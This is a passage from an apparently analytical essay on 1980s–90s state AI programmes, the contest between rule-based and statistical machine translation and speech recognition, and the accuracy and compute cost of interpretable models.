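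Alvey's directors moved some of the microchip budget to IKBS. They did not have to divide the budget between technologies in fixed shares, and Brian Oakley, who ran the programme, feared that the Treasury would take back any money they hadn't committed. By mid-1985 they had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, according to Hansard (1985), but had spent only £10 million. The IKBS researchers handed in good proposals on time, while GEC, one of Britain's largest electronics companies, would say that it was interested and would be ready in a year. The transfer is hard to read as a judgement on either technology, since it seems to have happened because the IKBS proposals arrived first.

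The results were uneven. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a journal column of the time, summarises an evaluation in which the consultant Erik Arnold called IKBS a big success in reviving British AI. Ringrose agrees that it strengthened research centres and brought more academics into the field, but finds that companies did very little of the work. Most projects were "uncle" projects, in which a firm supervised academics without putting in any money. Georghiou adds that few firms were willing or able to exploit the results. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware. Somebody compared that hardware to a Trabant and its American equivalent to a Ferrari. The requirement was also a national preference, but it concerned where the machine came from rather than whether people could read its programs.

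Alvey was due to finish in June 1988 (Keliher, 1987, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*). Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee wanted a much larger successor, with almost half the money for applications. Nothing of that size followed, and thirty years later Georghiou described Alvey as still the largest British programme of its kind.

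### Strategic Computing

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years of Strategic Computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* puts the whole programme at $1 billion over ten years. For 1984 to 1986 the plan allotted $295 million, including $159 million for a "technology base" that combined expert systems with vision, speech, new computer designs and chips. DARPA did not budget separately for explicit reasoning.

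The plan's executive summary presents expert systems as a way to make computers more adaptable. It cites "inflexible program logic" as a problem and never mentions people inspecting a machine's reasoning. DARPA acknowledged that commanders worried about autonomous systems at the start of a war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly. Its remedy was a more capable machine, though a commander with that worry might well want to read the rules the machine was following.

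Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought outsiders would not pay for a technology base unless they knew what weapons it would produce and when, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The programme therefore promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle and the pilot's assistant fell short of their goals, and DARPA went back to working separately on problems such as vision, planning and machine learning.

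DARPA also wanted a generic expert system that people could fill with knowledge from any field. Roland and Shiman's chapter on the programme's AI in *Strategic Computing* (2002) is about this search, and one of its headings is "The Failure to Connect". Even a perfect generic system would have left the bottleneck in place, because people would still have had to supply the rules. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never gained full access to its records, so their account is at least not the agency's own version.

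Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from November 1987 to September 1989, had a low opinion of expert systems and cut funding for AI. His view mattered a great deal because, as the National Academies point out, most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. By the early 1990s, Strategic Computing had given way to a programme for high-performance computing, meaning very fast general-purpose machines. Garvey quotes one participant in Strategic Computing who, without waiting for results, considered it a success because "We've got the money".

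### MCC and Cyc

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a for-profit consortium of 13 American companies, based in Austin, Texas. Its members funded it, so it is poor evidence about what states do. But it housed Cyc, the most determined attempt to overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by writing everything down.

Expert systems lacked common sense. A lending system might accept a 25-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history because it has no rule that people can't borrow before they are born. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, worked on this problem. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was studying it there and was told that no one was. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he predicted that ICOT would build its parallel machines, which he regarded as straightforward engineering. He argued that common sense needed scientific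 discoveries that nobody could schedule.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc at MCC in 1984 on the opposite assumption, that common sense was mainly a matter of quantity. His staff eventually wrote millions of everyday facts by hand in a logical language. In 1994 the project left MCC to become a company, Cycorp, which kept adding to the knowledge base for decades and sold it to specialised customers. Cyc never became the general foundation for other AI programs that Lenat had hoped for. Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules. Explicitness itself looks more clearly like the obstacle here than in the other cases, because Cyc's whole method was to write knowledge out by hand.

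### China's intelligent computer

China's 863 programme is named after the year and month it was founded, March 1986. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), one of the scientists behind it found it hard to ask for 200 million yuan a year, and the government approved 10 billion in total. The money covered 15 themes, from biotechnology to space. Theme 306 was the intelligent computer, and *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology* (2004) names it and Japan's Fifth Generation as the two important projects of the period for AI research.

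The theme began on the Japanese model but turned away from it early. Fu (2009), in *The Dawning High-performance Computer*, writes that its original goal was an intelligent computer. In March 1990 the theme's experts set up a national centre to build one, under Li Guojie, whose own research on search methods was close to the Japanese work. The experts then argued over whether to build an intelligent machine or a general parallel one. They concluded that the computer industry had settled on international standards and that a Prolog machine outside those standards had no great future, so they chose "general-purpose machines plus intelligent applications".

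Fu lists the Chinese team's reasons for favouring a computer with several ordinary processors. It offered better value than minicomputers and mainframes. No foreign company had a monopoly yet, so China could hope to catch up. The hardest part was software, which suited the team, and one machine could lead to a series. None of these reasons concerns how well rule-based reasoning works, and the formula left room for rule-based software on the new machines.

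A Western embargo also restricted the sale of fast computers to China. A Chinese oil company that obtained one had to keep it in a glass room, and American engineers held the key and watched what the machine was doing. A general-purpose computer could free China from such arrangements, but a Prolog machine could not, because it could not have run the oil company's programs.

In 1992 the 863 programme gave the centre 2 million yuan for the first machine, Dawning 1. Five of the centre's engineers went to Silicon Valley, where parts were easier to get, and returned after 11 months with working circuit boards. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) describes the result as China's first computer of its type, with several processors sharing one memory. Fu believes the company formed in 1995 to sell the series would never have existed if the experts had kept to the Japanese path. That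 is plausible, though Fu had interviewed Li and was presenting Dawning as a model for Chinese industry.

The centre kept the word "intelligent" in its name throughout. NCIC's *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing*, the centre's own description, lists both high-performance computers and intelligent systems among its research subjects. This is close to drift, except that the money went to conventional computers rather than a rival method of AI. The decision came two years before ICOT demonstrated its final prototype, so the Chinese experts weren't reacting to the Japanese project's outcome.

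### The cases against the three tests

| Programme | Budget and explicit share | Name | Money | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvey, 1983–88 | £350 million; about 13% for IKBS | Kept to the end | IKBS gained, then the programme ended | Mostly academic |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | About $1 billion; no separate share | Gave way to high-performance computing | AI cut after 1987 | Two main applications fell short |
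| Cyc at MCC, 1984–94 | Private money | Kept, later by Cycorp | Continued outside MCC | Specialised customers |
| 863 intelligent computer, from 1986 | Part of 10 billion yuan for 15 themes | "Intelligent" kept | General parallel machines from 1990 | General servers, no Prolog machine |

The table contains no case of a state comparing an explicit system with an opaque model on the same task and choosing the opaque one. China chose standard processors over Prolog hardware. DARPA spent most of its money on faster general computers, which can run rules as well as statistics. British companies neglected IKBS research but did not adopt neural networks in its place. Donahue argues in *The Next Generation Computer* that "AI" meant different things in Japan and the United States, which complicates these comparisons.

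The sponsors of these programmes wanted exports, weapons or independence from foreign suppliers, and none preferred explicit methods for safety reasons. They could drop the methods without giving up their aims.

### Paying customers in Japan

Companies went on using expert systems while governments were losing interest in them. The best evidence comes from a panel on Japan that Feigenbaum chaired for the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), an American body. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994) describes the panel's visits to 19 sites in March 1992. The panel first published its report in May 1993.

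One of its examples was Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses. The company learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority of a small AI firm and invested about $3.5 million in using them to make its factories more efficient. It estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year, according to the Stanford University News Service. Thousands of expert systems were in routine use around the world. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan had caught up with the United States in the number and quality of its applications, and the number was growing faster in Japan.

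Feigenbaum had spent his career promoting expert systems, the company estimated the savings itself, and a panel that visits users will mostly hear from people who still use the product. Even so, a manufacturer has little reason to keep paying for a system that loses money. The panel's examples also suggest that the bottleneck mattered least in narrow tasks, such as scheduling a factory or diagnosing faults in a known machine, where the company already employs people who know how to do the work.

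Hitachi and Fujitsu sold the software and helped customers with it, while large American computer makers offered almost no support. Feigenbaum thought this was one reason applications in the United States were "good but getting worse". Tech Monitor reported on a Japanese survey of 160 companies running or developing expert systems. The survey found 332 systems in use, up from 250 a year earlier. Users complained most about bugs in the tools for building the systems and about poor user interfaces.

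## Rules against statistics in translation and speech

Machine translation and speech recognition provide the closest thing to a fair comparison between explicit reasoning systems and statistical methods, because sponsors scored both on the same material. In translation, a mature rule-based program still conveyed meaning better than its statistical competitor in 1993. In speech recognition, statistical methods were performing better by the end of the 1980s. Eurotra, Europe's big investment in rule-based translation, never took part in such a comparison, so its troubles need a separate explanation.

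### Eurotra's task and its money

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had to address its citizens in all their languages and ran the largest translation service in the world. In 1976 its executive, the European Commission, acquired Systran, an American program that translates with hand-written rules and large dictionaries. Developers had to build each language pair separately, and by 1987 the Commission had only a handful. Perschke (1987), in *EUROTRA*, counted nine official languages, which form 72 pairs if each direction is a separate pair.

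In its *Council Decision of 4 November 1982*, the Council of the European Communities adopted a programme for a new system that would cover every official language. Perschke, who ran it for the Commission, put the first budget at 16 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), plus about 10 million from the member states. The cost grew as Spain and Portugal joined and the work fell behind schedule. According to a European Parliament report (1990), the Community's share rose from 16 million to 27.5 million, and a further 10 million was under discussion. The Council approved that money in November 1990, according to CORDIS, the Community's research database.

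Member states paid roughly as much again. *EUROTRA* (Arnold and Sadler, 1992) puts the total for 1985 to 1990 at about 44 million ECU. With the 17 million planned for the last two years, the public cost comes to about 60 million, more than twice the first estimate. It was still small beside ESPRIT, the Community's information technology programme, which received around 1,600 million from the Community between 1987 and 1992.

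The Community wanted cheaper translation and a European language industry. Eurotra's designers also had a practical reason to want readable rules, since linguists at some 17 university institutes had to write them and fit them together. Lau (1987) describes the goal as a system that people could extend and repair, and whose output they would still have to correct. In *MT in the 1970s and 1980s*, former participants Arnold, des Tombe and Krauwer (2007) recall choosing a notation that would make the rule writers' work easier. Nobody seems to have argued that readable rules would make the translations safer to rely on.

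### One sentence through Eurotra

Arnold and Sadler use the sentence "John kissed Mary". Translating it into French would go roughly as follows:

1. Analysis splits "kissed" into the verb "kiss" and a marker for past time. It groups the words into phrases and identifies John as the subject and Mary as the object.
2. Analysis then produces an "interface structure", which leaves out most of what is peculiar to English. "Kiss" is the governor, John is its first argument and Mary its second, and the time is past.
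3. Transfer replaces "kiss" with "embrasser" and keeps the rest of the structure.
4. Synthesis applies French grammar, which supplies the auxiliary verb and the word order: "John a embrassé Mary."

The transfer rule for such sentences looks like this:

```
A:{cat=s} [ B:gov, C:arg1, D:arg2 ]  =>  A <B,C,D>
```

The left side of the rule matches any sentence with a governor and two arguments. The right side makes the program translate the three parts and reassemble them as a sentence. The rule is so general that a linguist would normally leave it to the program's defaults.

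This design kept the 72 pairs manageable. Each language group wrote analysis and synthesis for its own language once, and only the transfer step was specific to each pair. A smaller transfer step therefore meant less work when adding a language.

The general rule would mistranslate "John misses Mary" because French makes the person missed the subject, as in "Mary manque à John." The advantage of a readable method is that a linguist who saw the error could look at the interface structure, find that the analysis was right, and write a special transfer rule that swaps this verb's arguments. The disadvantage is that somebody has to notice and write down each exception, which is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck again.

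In practice the linguists often couldn't work this way. Arnold and colleagues recall that the first level of analysis produced huge numbers of candidate structures, most of which the program threw away at the next level. A test run could take hours or days. Linguists began adding tricks to their grammars to make them run faster, so the rules no longer described only the language.

The groups also had to agree on what an interface structure should contain, but linguists had not settled how to treat tense, modality or coordination. Another question was scope, or which words another word applies to. In "your free second cup of coffee", for instance, only the second cup is free. The groups' representatives once voted on whether scope was an important problem for the project and decided it was minor.

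### What came of Eurotra

In 1987 an independent panel chaired by A. E. Pannenborg praised Eurotra's linguistic research but sharply criticised its management, patchy dictionary work and poor software, according to the European Parliament's report. By 1990 Eurotra had modules working on telecommunications texts for some 50 language pairs, and nearly 12,000 dictionary entries. The plan, set out in CORDIS's *Research and development programme (EEC) for a machine translation system*, called for about 20,000 entries and an operational prototype. Parliament's rapporteur expected only a scientific prototype by 1992.

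Brian Oakley, who had run Alvey, is blunter in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason; the EUROTRA Experience*. He writes that nobody built an operational prototype, and that the participants barely evaluated performance, no doubt because they thought there was nothing to evaluate. He blames the choice of academics over software firms, and too much attention to grammar and too little to dictionaries and collections of text. He considers Eurotra's main achievement to be the research community it built across Europe.

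Maegaard gives a more positive account in *EUROTRA, History and Results*. Her group in Copenhagen used Eurotra's technology to build PaTrans, which translates chemical patents from English into Danish. A translation company had used it since May 1994 and was saving 60% to 75% of its translator costs. That figure comes from its developers, but Oakley also mentions the Danish work with approval. Maegaard and Oakley disagree mostly about what counts as a prototype.

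Meanwhile, the Commission's own staff were using Systran. Senez (1994) reports that the Commission processed 4,000 pages of machine translation in 1988 and 120,000 in 1993. Eurotra's participants had expected Systran's approach to fail because it had no linguistic theory behind it and would be impossible to maintain or extend. Oakley agrees that Systran's engineering was poor, and attributes its performance to years of investment in its dictionaries, which nobody could extract for use elsewhere.

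So Eurotra lost to Systran, another rule-based program, whose rules were harder to work with. Although people had written Systran by hand, it resembled a rule base too large for anyone to understand as a whole. After Eurotra, the Commission spent most of its research money on dictionaries, text collections and practical tools for translators.

### How Candide chose a translation

IBM's Candide learned to translate French into English from existing translations. In *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994) explain the method through a fiction. Suppose that a French sentence f began life as an English sentence e, and that a noisy channel turned the English into French. To translate f is to guess the most probable original, which the team wrote as ê:

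ê = argmax over e of Pr(e | f) = argmax over e of Pr(f | e) × Pr(e)

"Argmax" means the e for which the expression is largest. The second step uses Bayes' theorem, which states that Pr(e | f) = Pr(f | e) × Pr(e) / Pr(f). The French sentence is the same for every candidate, so dividing by Pr(f) doesn't change which candidate has the highest probability.

Pr(f | e) is the translation model. It measures how well an English candidate accounts for the French words. Pr(e) is the language model, which measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of English. Take "Le chien a mangé mes devoirs", where "devoirs" can mean either homework or duties. With invented probabilities, three candidates might compare like this:

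| English candidate | Translation model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ate my homework | 0.002 | 0.0000004 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The dog ate my duties | 0.005 | 0.00000001 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The dog ate homework my | 0.002 | 0.000000000001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The translation model scores "duties" higher, but English speakers rarely write about dogs eating duties, so the overall score for "homework" is 16 times higher. The language model also eliminates the candidate with scrambled words, without anyone having to write a rule about where "my" goes.

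IBM's team estimated the translation probabilities from about 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from the debates of the Canadian Parliament, which are recorded in both English and French. The training program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then used these probabilities to estimate which words matched in each pair of sentences, revised the probabilities based on those matches, and repeated the process. If "homework" and "devoirs" kept appearing in the same sentence pairs, the probability linking them rose. Later stages added probabilities for English words that change position, disappear or become several French words, as "not" becomes "ne ... pas".

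The language model predicted each English word from the two before it. The training text contained about 75 million different three-word sequences, and some 54 million of them occurred only once. Estimates from so few examples are poor, so the team combined them with the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

A person can look up any one of these numbers, so parts of Candide are decomposable in Lipton's sense. But Candide chooses a sentence by comparing products of many numbers across many candidates. Berger and colleagues could tell that only 5% of the errors came from the program missing the highest-scoring sentence. In the other 95%, a wrong translation scored highest, and there was no single line to correct, unlike in the case of "John misses Mary".

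Candide supplemented its statistics with rules, however. It translated names and numbers by rule, and its programmers rearranged English phrases such as "my aunt's pen" to look more like French before training. *Candide* (DellaPietra and DellaPietra, 1994) describes the system's aim as combining statistics with linguistic knowledge from human experts.

### The ARPA translation tests, 1992 to 1994

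DARPA, which was called ARPA for part of this period, funded Candide and two other research systems. Pangloss, from three American universities, translated Spanish using grammar and knowledge about the world. Lingstat, from the company Dragon Systems, translated Japanese using a mixture of statistics and linguistic rules. The agency also invited commercial and institutional programs to translate the same texts.

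The three research systems worked from different languages, which made them hard to compare. The organisers tried anyway in 1992. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, reports that professionals translated 12 Wall Street Journal articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back, and readers answered questions about the result. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, by White, O'Connell and O'Mara, explains that the organisers gave this up because nobody could separate the machine's mistakes from changes the first translator had made. It is sounder to compare a research system with an established program for the same language.

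White and O'Connell report in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* that each system in the 1993 round translated 22 articles, eight of them general news and 14 about mergers and acquisitions. Eleven native speakers of English judged the results in three ways. For fluency, they rated each sentence's English from 1 to 5 without seeing a correct translation. For adequacy, the organisers cut an expert's translation into fragments, and the judges rated how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine's output. For comprehension, they answered multiple-choice questions using only the machine's text.

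The organisers converted the marks to a scale with a maximum of 1, and they re-scored the 1992 translations by the new method. For French, the fully automatic results were these:

| | Systran | Candide |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, 1992 | 0.686 | 0.575 |
| Adequacy, 1993 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| Fluency, 1992 | 0.466 | 0.511 |
| Fluency, 1993 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| Comprehension, 1993 | 0.813 | 0.729 |

Systran, the mature rule-based program, led on adequacy in both years and on comprehension in 1993. Candide produced slightly more fluent English, as expected, because it multiplies each candidate translation's score by its likelihood as English. Candide's adequacy gap also narrowed from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year, even though Systran's developers had improved their program too.

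The January 1994 round used 20 articles per language and 30 judges. The organisers changed the scale so that the worst mark counted as 0 instead of 0.2, which rules out direct comparison of the adequacy and fluency scores with those of 1993. These are the best production systems in French and Spanish beside the research systems:

| | Adequacy | Fluency | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLT (French) | 0.786 | 0.554 | 0.851 |
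| Candide (French) | 0.638 | 0.524 | 0.781 |
| SPANAM (Spanish) | 0.719 | 0.520 | 0.798 |
| Pangloss (Spanish) | 0.377 | 0.176 | 0.570 |

XLT was a commercial program, and SPANAM belonged to the Pan American Health Organization, which used it every day. Pangloss, the most ambitious explicit system in the programme, came last in Spanish on all three measures, behind another system that people had written by hand. In Japanese, Lingstat had the best comprehension score, 0.509, and the worst scores for adequacy and fluency.

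Systran had the lowest comprehension score of any French system that January, 0.684, well below Candide's. White and colleagues report that it had improved on all three measures since 1993, which is puzzling because it scored 0.813 that year. Either way, a single round with 20 articles is a weak basis for ranking methods.

ARPA raised the number of articles to 100 per language in August 1994. In *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, White found that Candide was by then comparable to the mature production systems. The clearest pattern across the whole series was that systems with the most training did best. Training meant years of dictionary work for Systran and a huge body of translated text for Candide. The tests could not show how much of the high scores came from the core approach and how much from accumulated knowledge, so White suggested giving every system the same sample texts to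 learn from.

At the time, some specialists thought statistical translation had failed. Boitet (1995), in *Factors for success (and failure) in Machine Translation*, called Candide a conceptual and operational failure, given the effort and the initial claims. He wrote that its results were worse than Systran's even on the Canadian debates it had been trained on. Boitet belonged to a Grenoble group with a long record in rule-based translation, but the 1993 scores gave his view some support.

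His verdict was wrong as a forecast. Other researchers took up IBM's models around 2000, when they had far more translated text and much cheaper computers. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system for most languages in 2007. Rule-based developers could also use faster computers, but they still had to write the dictionary entries themselves. This difference fits Richard Sutton's argument that methods able to exploit more computation win in the long run.

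### Speech from Hearsay-II to hidden Markov models

ARPA had set a contest in speech two decades earlier. In 1971 it began a five-year programme whose target was a machine that could follow connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of the sentences. Carnegie Mellon University presented two systems in 1976, which used the same 1,011-word vocabulary.

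Hearsay-II divided the work among modules for levels such as syllables, words and phrases. Each module posted its guesses, with ratings, on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could build on them. A person could read the blackboard and see how the system had built an interpretation. Harpy instead combined the grammar and the pronunciations beforehand into one network of about 15,000 states, in which every path represented a permitted sentence. As the sound came in, Harpy followed the most promising paths and dropped the rest.

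Harpy interpreted about 95% of its test sentences correctly and Hearsay-II about 90%, and Harpy needed much less computation. Teams elsewhere scored far lower, but their systems allowed a much wider range of sentences, so the percentages aren't a fair ranking of the methods. People had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations, so its success wasn't a victory for opaque models either. The idea of a single network came from an earlier program by James Baker, who later helped found the company behind Lingstat. Baker's program searched every path through the network, and Harpy saved time by dropping the unpromising ones.

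Baker's program had used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a path through a series of states, which roughly correspond to parts of sounds. Each state produces acoustic measurements with certain probabilities, which are estimated from recordings during training. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the sound. It picks the words that maximise Pr(sound | words) × Pr(words), which is Candide's formula with sound in place of French. IBM's translation team had taken the idea from speech recognition.

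From the late 1980s, DARPA gave all its contractors the same recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards scored the results. The usual measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which used hidden Markov models, recognised speech from people whose voices were not in its training data. It got between 71% and 96% of the words right in a vocabulary of about 1,000, depending on how tightly a grammar limited what speakers could say. Recognisers that relied on phoneticians' hand-written rules fell behind, and by the early 1990s nearly every entrant used hidden Markov models.

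Here explicit rules lost to a statistical method in a fair test. Speech was especially hard to write rules for, because people recognise sounds without knowing how they do it. The winning recognisers still had some readable parts, including pronunciation dictionaries that people had written. Researchers could also see which sequence of states the program had chosen for a recording, so the models that beat hand-written rules were not yet fully opaque.

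### What output scores leave out

ARPA's judges saw only the finished English. White considered such "black box" testing inevitable because the systems worked so differently inside. It also kept developers from getting credit for an elegant theory alone, and Eurotra might have gone better if somebody had regularly scored its output. But the benefits of readable rules mostly arise before or after the output, and the judges didn't assess those stages.

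One benefit is that users can repair the system. A company that uses PaTrans maintains its own dictionaries of technical terms and can add a missing term. ARPA's rules for the January 1994 test made developers freeze their systems once the test began and forbade new vocabulary. That was fair to all the developers, but the test didn't measure how quickly a person could find and fix a mistake.

A rule-based program may also be able to detect when a sentence falls outside its grammar. PaTrans marks such sentences so that the person correcting the text will look at them closely. In a patent on lubricating oil that Maegaard quotes, it translated the first sentence correctly and marked the second, which did contain errors. An adequacy score does not take such warnings into account.

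ARPA's 1993 scale can even penalise caution. Suppose one program translates 60% of the fragments perfectly and leaves the rest blank, while another translates all of them with a mediocre average of 3.5 out of 5. The cautious program scores 0.68 and the mediocre one 0.70. Arnold and Sadler write that Eurotra's main prototype was designed so that whatever it produced would normally be correct, and this scale can give that kind of design the lower score.

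Averages hide dangerous mistakes too. If a program drops the "not" from a report that regulators did not approve a merger, it might get the lowest mark for that fragment. French articles averaged 33 fragments, so the error would lower the article's adequacy score by about 0.024 and need not lower its fluency score at all.

ARPA did at first measure how well people worked with the systems. In 1993, novice translators took 62.5% as long with Candide's drafts as without them, and their adequacy score rose slightly, from 0.840 to 0.850. The organisers dropped this measure in August 1994 because it depended too much on the translators' skill and the software around the engine. Keeping it would not necessarily have helped the readable systems, since Candide's users did well without being able to follow its reasoning. A sponsor that values readability would have to test it directly, for example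 by planting errors in each system and timing how long a linguist takes to correct them.

Automatic scoring made the problem worse. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. It is quick enough to run after every change to a program, but it favors systems that learn their phrasing from texts similar to the references. Human judges later rated Systran well above statistical systems that had beaten it on BLEU.

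Developers of rule-based and statistical systems, meanwhile, borrowed from each other. Hovy (1994) describes Pangloss as a fundamentally symbolic system with newer, more statistical components. By 1991 even Eurotra was funding a project on adding probabilities to its rules, though Arnold and Sadler still thought some rule-based part should remain. Such mixtures would make it hard to spot a drift from rules toward statistics.

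### The Commission changes systems

The European Commission kept its version of Systran for more than three decades, then gave it up mainly because of a lawsuit rather than its quality. Systran's owner had sued the Commission for letting another firm work on the software. In December 2010 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission, which suspended the service. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2013, but by then the Commission had built a replacement.

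The new service, MT@EC, opened in 2013. It was statistical and ran on Moses, free software that matched up words using IBM's models from the Candide project. The Commission trained it on the millions of sentences that its own translators had produced. The pressure to change came from the number of languages as well as the quality of each translation. The 24 official languages now made 552 pairs, and Systran had covered only a small fraction of them. Linguists would have needed many years to write rules for the rest, whereas the translations for training already existed.

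In November 2017 the Commission replaced MT@EC with eTranslation, which uses neural networks. These convert a whole sentence into long lists of numbers and generate the translation from them word by word. The translations usually read more smoothly, but there is no table where a linguist could look up the probability that "homework" becomes "devoirs". Within seven years the Commission had moved from hand-written rules to inspectable probabilities and then to an opaque model. It had used Systran to get translations quickly and cheaply, so it did not abandon any stated preference for readable rules.

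## What interpretable models give up in controlled tests

Interpretable models lose little performance on many tabular datasets. Interpretable language models seem to lose little as long as they keep a channel that people can't read, but a great deal when that channel is removed. A controlled test, unlike the contests in machine translation, holds data and effort constant and changes only whether people must be able to read the model.

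### Two ways to state the cost

Suppose two teams train language models on the same text, and one team has to keep its model readable. If both teams use the same amount of computation, the difference between their scores is the score gap at equal compute. If the team with the readable model instead adds computation until its score matches the other team's, the ratio of its computation to theirs is the compute multiplier at equal score. A multiplier of 3 means the readable model needs three times as much training computation to match the opaque one.

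A small gap can go with a large multiplier. Researchers usually measure a language model's loss, the penalty it incurs for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss falls slowly as the training computation C grows:

L(C) = a × C^(−α)

Here a and α are constants estimated from a series of training runs. If the readable model's loss is higher by a fraction g at every budget, it needs m times the budget to catch up, where

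(1 + g) × m^(−α) = 1, and therefore m = (1 + g)^(1/α).

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) estimated α at 0.060 for ordinary language models. At that value, a model whose loss is 1% higher needs about 1.2 times as much compute to close the gap, one whose loss is 5% higher needs 2.3 times as much, and one whose loss is 10% higher needs 4.9 times as much. A laboratory would have to more than double its spending on chips to close a 5% gap, which a minister might consider small.

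The formula assumes g is the same at every budget. If g grows with scale, so does the multiplier. If the readable model's loss levels off too early, no budget is large enough for it to match the opaque model.

### Tables of facts

Rudin argues that choosing an interpretable model often sacrifices no accuracy, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends on much that no application form records, so even the best model is wrong fairly often, and many others are nearly as accurate. Statisticians call this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. Madsen and colleagues cite research that found these sets to be large in practice, with structurally different models performing equally well. On FICO's loan records, a list of two rules came within two points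 of the best neural network. However, finding the simple model can take more computation or skill than training an opaque one.

We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* summarises an article by Rudin and Joanna Radin about FICO's 2018 competition. The organisers wanted teams to build a complicated black box for the loan records and then explain it. Rudin's team ignored this and submitted a model that people could read directly. IBM's winning entry, the list of two rules, was also readable, so at least two teams didn't need a black box.

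*We Count* concludes that an explainable model "can always be constructed", but one dataset cannot support such a general claim. Rudin's own claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful features.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable models on a much larger collection of 216 real datasets. They used nine methods to predict a quantity on 137 of the datasets and seven to choose between two categories on the other 79. For each method and dataset, they made up to 50 attempts to find good settings and required the final training to finish within 300 seconds on a single processor core. The settings also kept the models small, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to six questions in a row.

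Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best overall. An EBM adds up a curve for each fact in the table and, if needed, a surface for certain pairs of facts:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A loan officer could look at the curve for the age of an applicant's accounts and read off how much each extra year adds to the score.

On datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did about as well as EBMs, and plain linear models came near the bottom. On datasets with two categories, EBMs had a slight edge and naive Bayes did badly. The other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which method would do best. This overlap fits Rudin's picture of many models being about equally good on the yes-or-no questions that lenders and hospitals often face.

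The benchmark contained no opaque models, so it cannot measure the score gap between them and interpretable ones. For that comparison, Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. That study compared seven modern additive models, including EBMs, with seven widely used machine learning methods on 20 tables.

Even among readable models, a demand for brevity can reduce accuracy. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well relative to the other methods as the datasets grew. Giving it more time made no difference. A short formula can miss useful detail in a large dataset, and symbolic regression's formulas stayed short however much data it had. Billa and colleagues suspect that it penalises length too heavily when choosing among formulas.

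Making a model smaller can also make it slower to train. Billa and colleagues tested the kind of optimal sparse tree that McTavish and colleagues had worked on. These trees were much smaller than ordinary decision trees and nearly as accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. Both kinds of tree are readable, so this isn't a compute multiplier for interpretability as such. The increase is also manageable, because 100 times a very short training run is still short. Doubling the compute used to train a large language model would add far more computation.

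### Turning sentences into facts

Text doesn't come in meaningful columns, but a program can try to create them. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, measured what this costs in a task called natural language inference. The program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In one example, two girls are playing soccer in a park, and the question is whether it follows that the children are outdoors. The readable version works like this:

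1. A language model splits each sentence into simple statements, such as that the girls are in a park.
2. A second model rewrites each statement as triples, which link two terms by one of 28 permitted relations, as in "girl CapableOf play".
3. The program looks up connecting facts in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Here it finds that a girl is a child and that a park is outdoors.
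4. A third model, with 0.8 billion parameters, sees only the triples and answers that the second sentence follows.

For comparison, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same 0.8-billion-parameter model in the same way on the original sentences. On simple image captions, the model trained on triples was 1.9 points less accurate (89.7% against 91.6%). On a harder test, where people had written the second sentence to fool language models, it was 9 to 14 points less accurate. Adding about 600,000 training examples recovered only 0.6 of a point. The right answer in the harder test often depends on a date, a number or a comparison, and such details are probably lost when the text is converted to triples.

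In exchange for the lost points, an auditor can check every triple against the sentence it came from, correct a wrong one and run the model again. But opaque models wrote the triples and another opaque model drew the conclusion from them, so the auditor can read the evidence but not the reasoning. The two versions also used unequal amounts of compute, because the readable one had to run an additional model with 9 billion parameters to extract the triples.

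When the classifier received both the sentences and the triples, it scored 92.1% on the captions, slightly better than with the sentences alone. Boufouss and colleagues still kept the sentences out of their main system. A model that receives both can ignore the triples, so the auditor would no longer know what the answer depended on.

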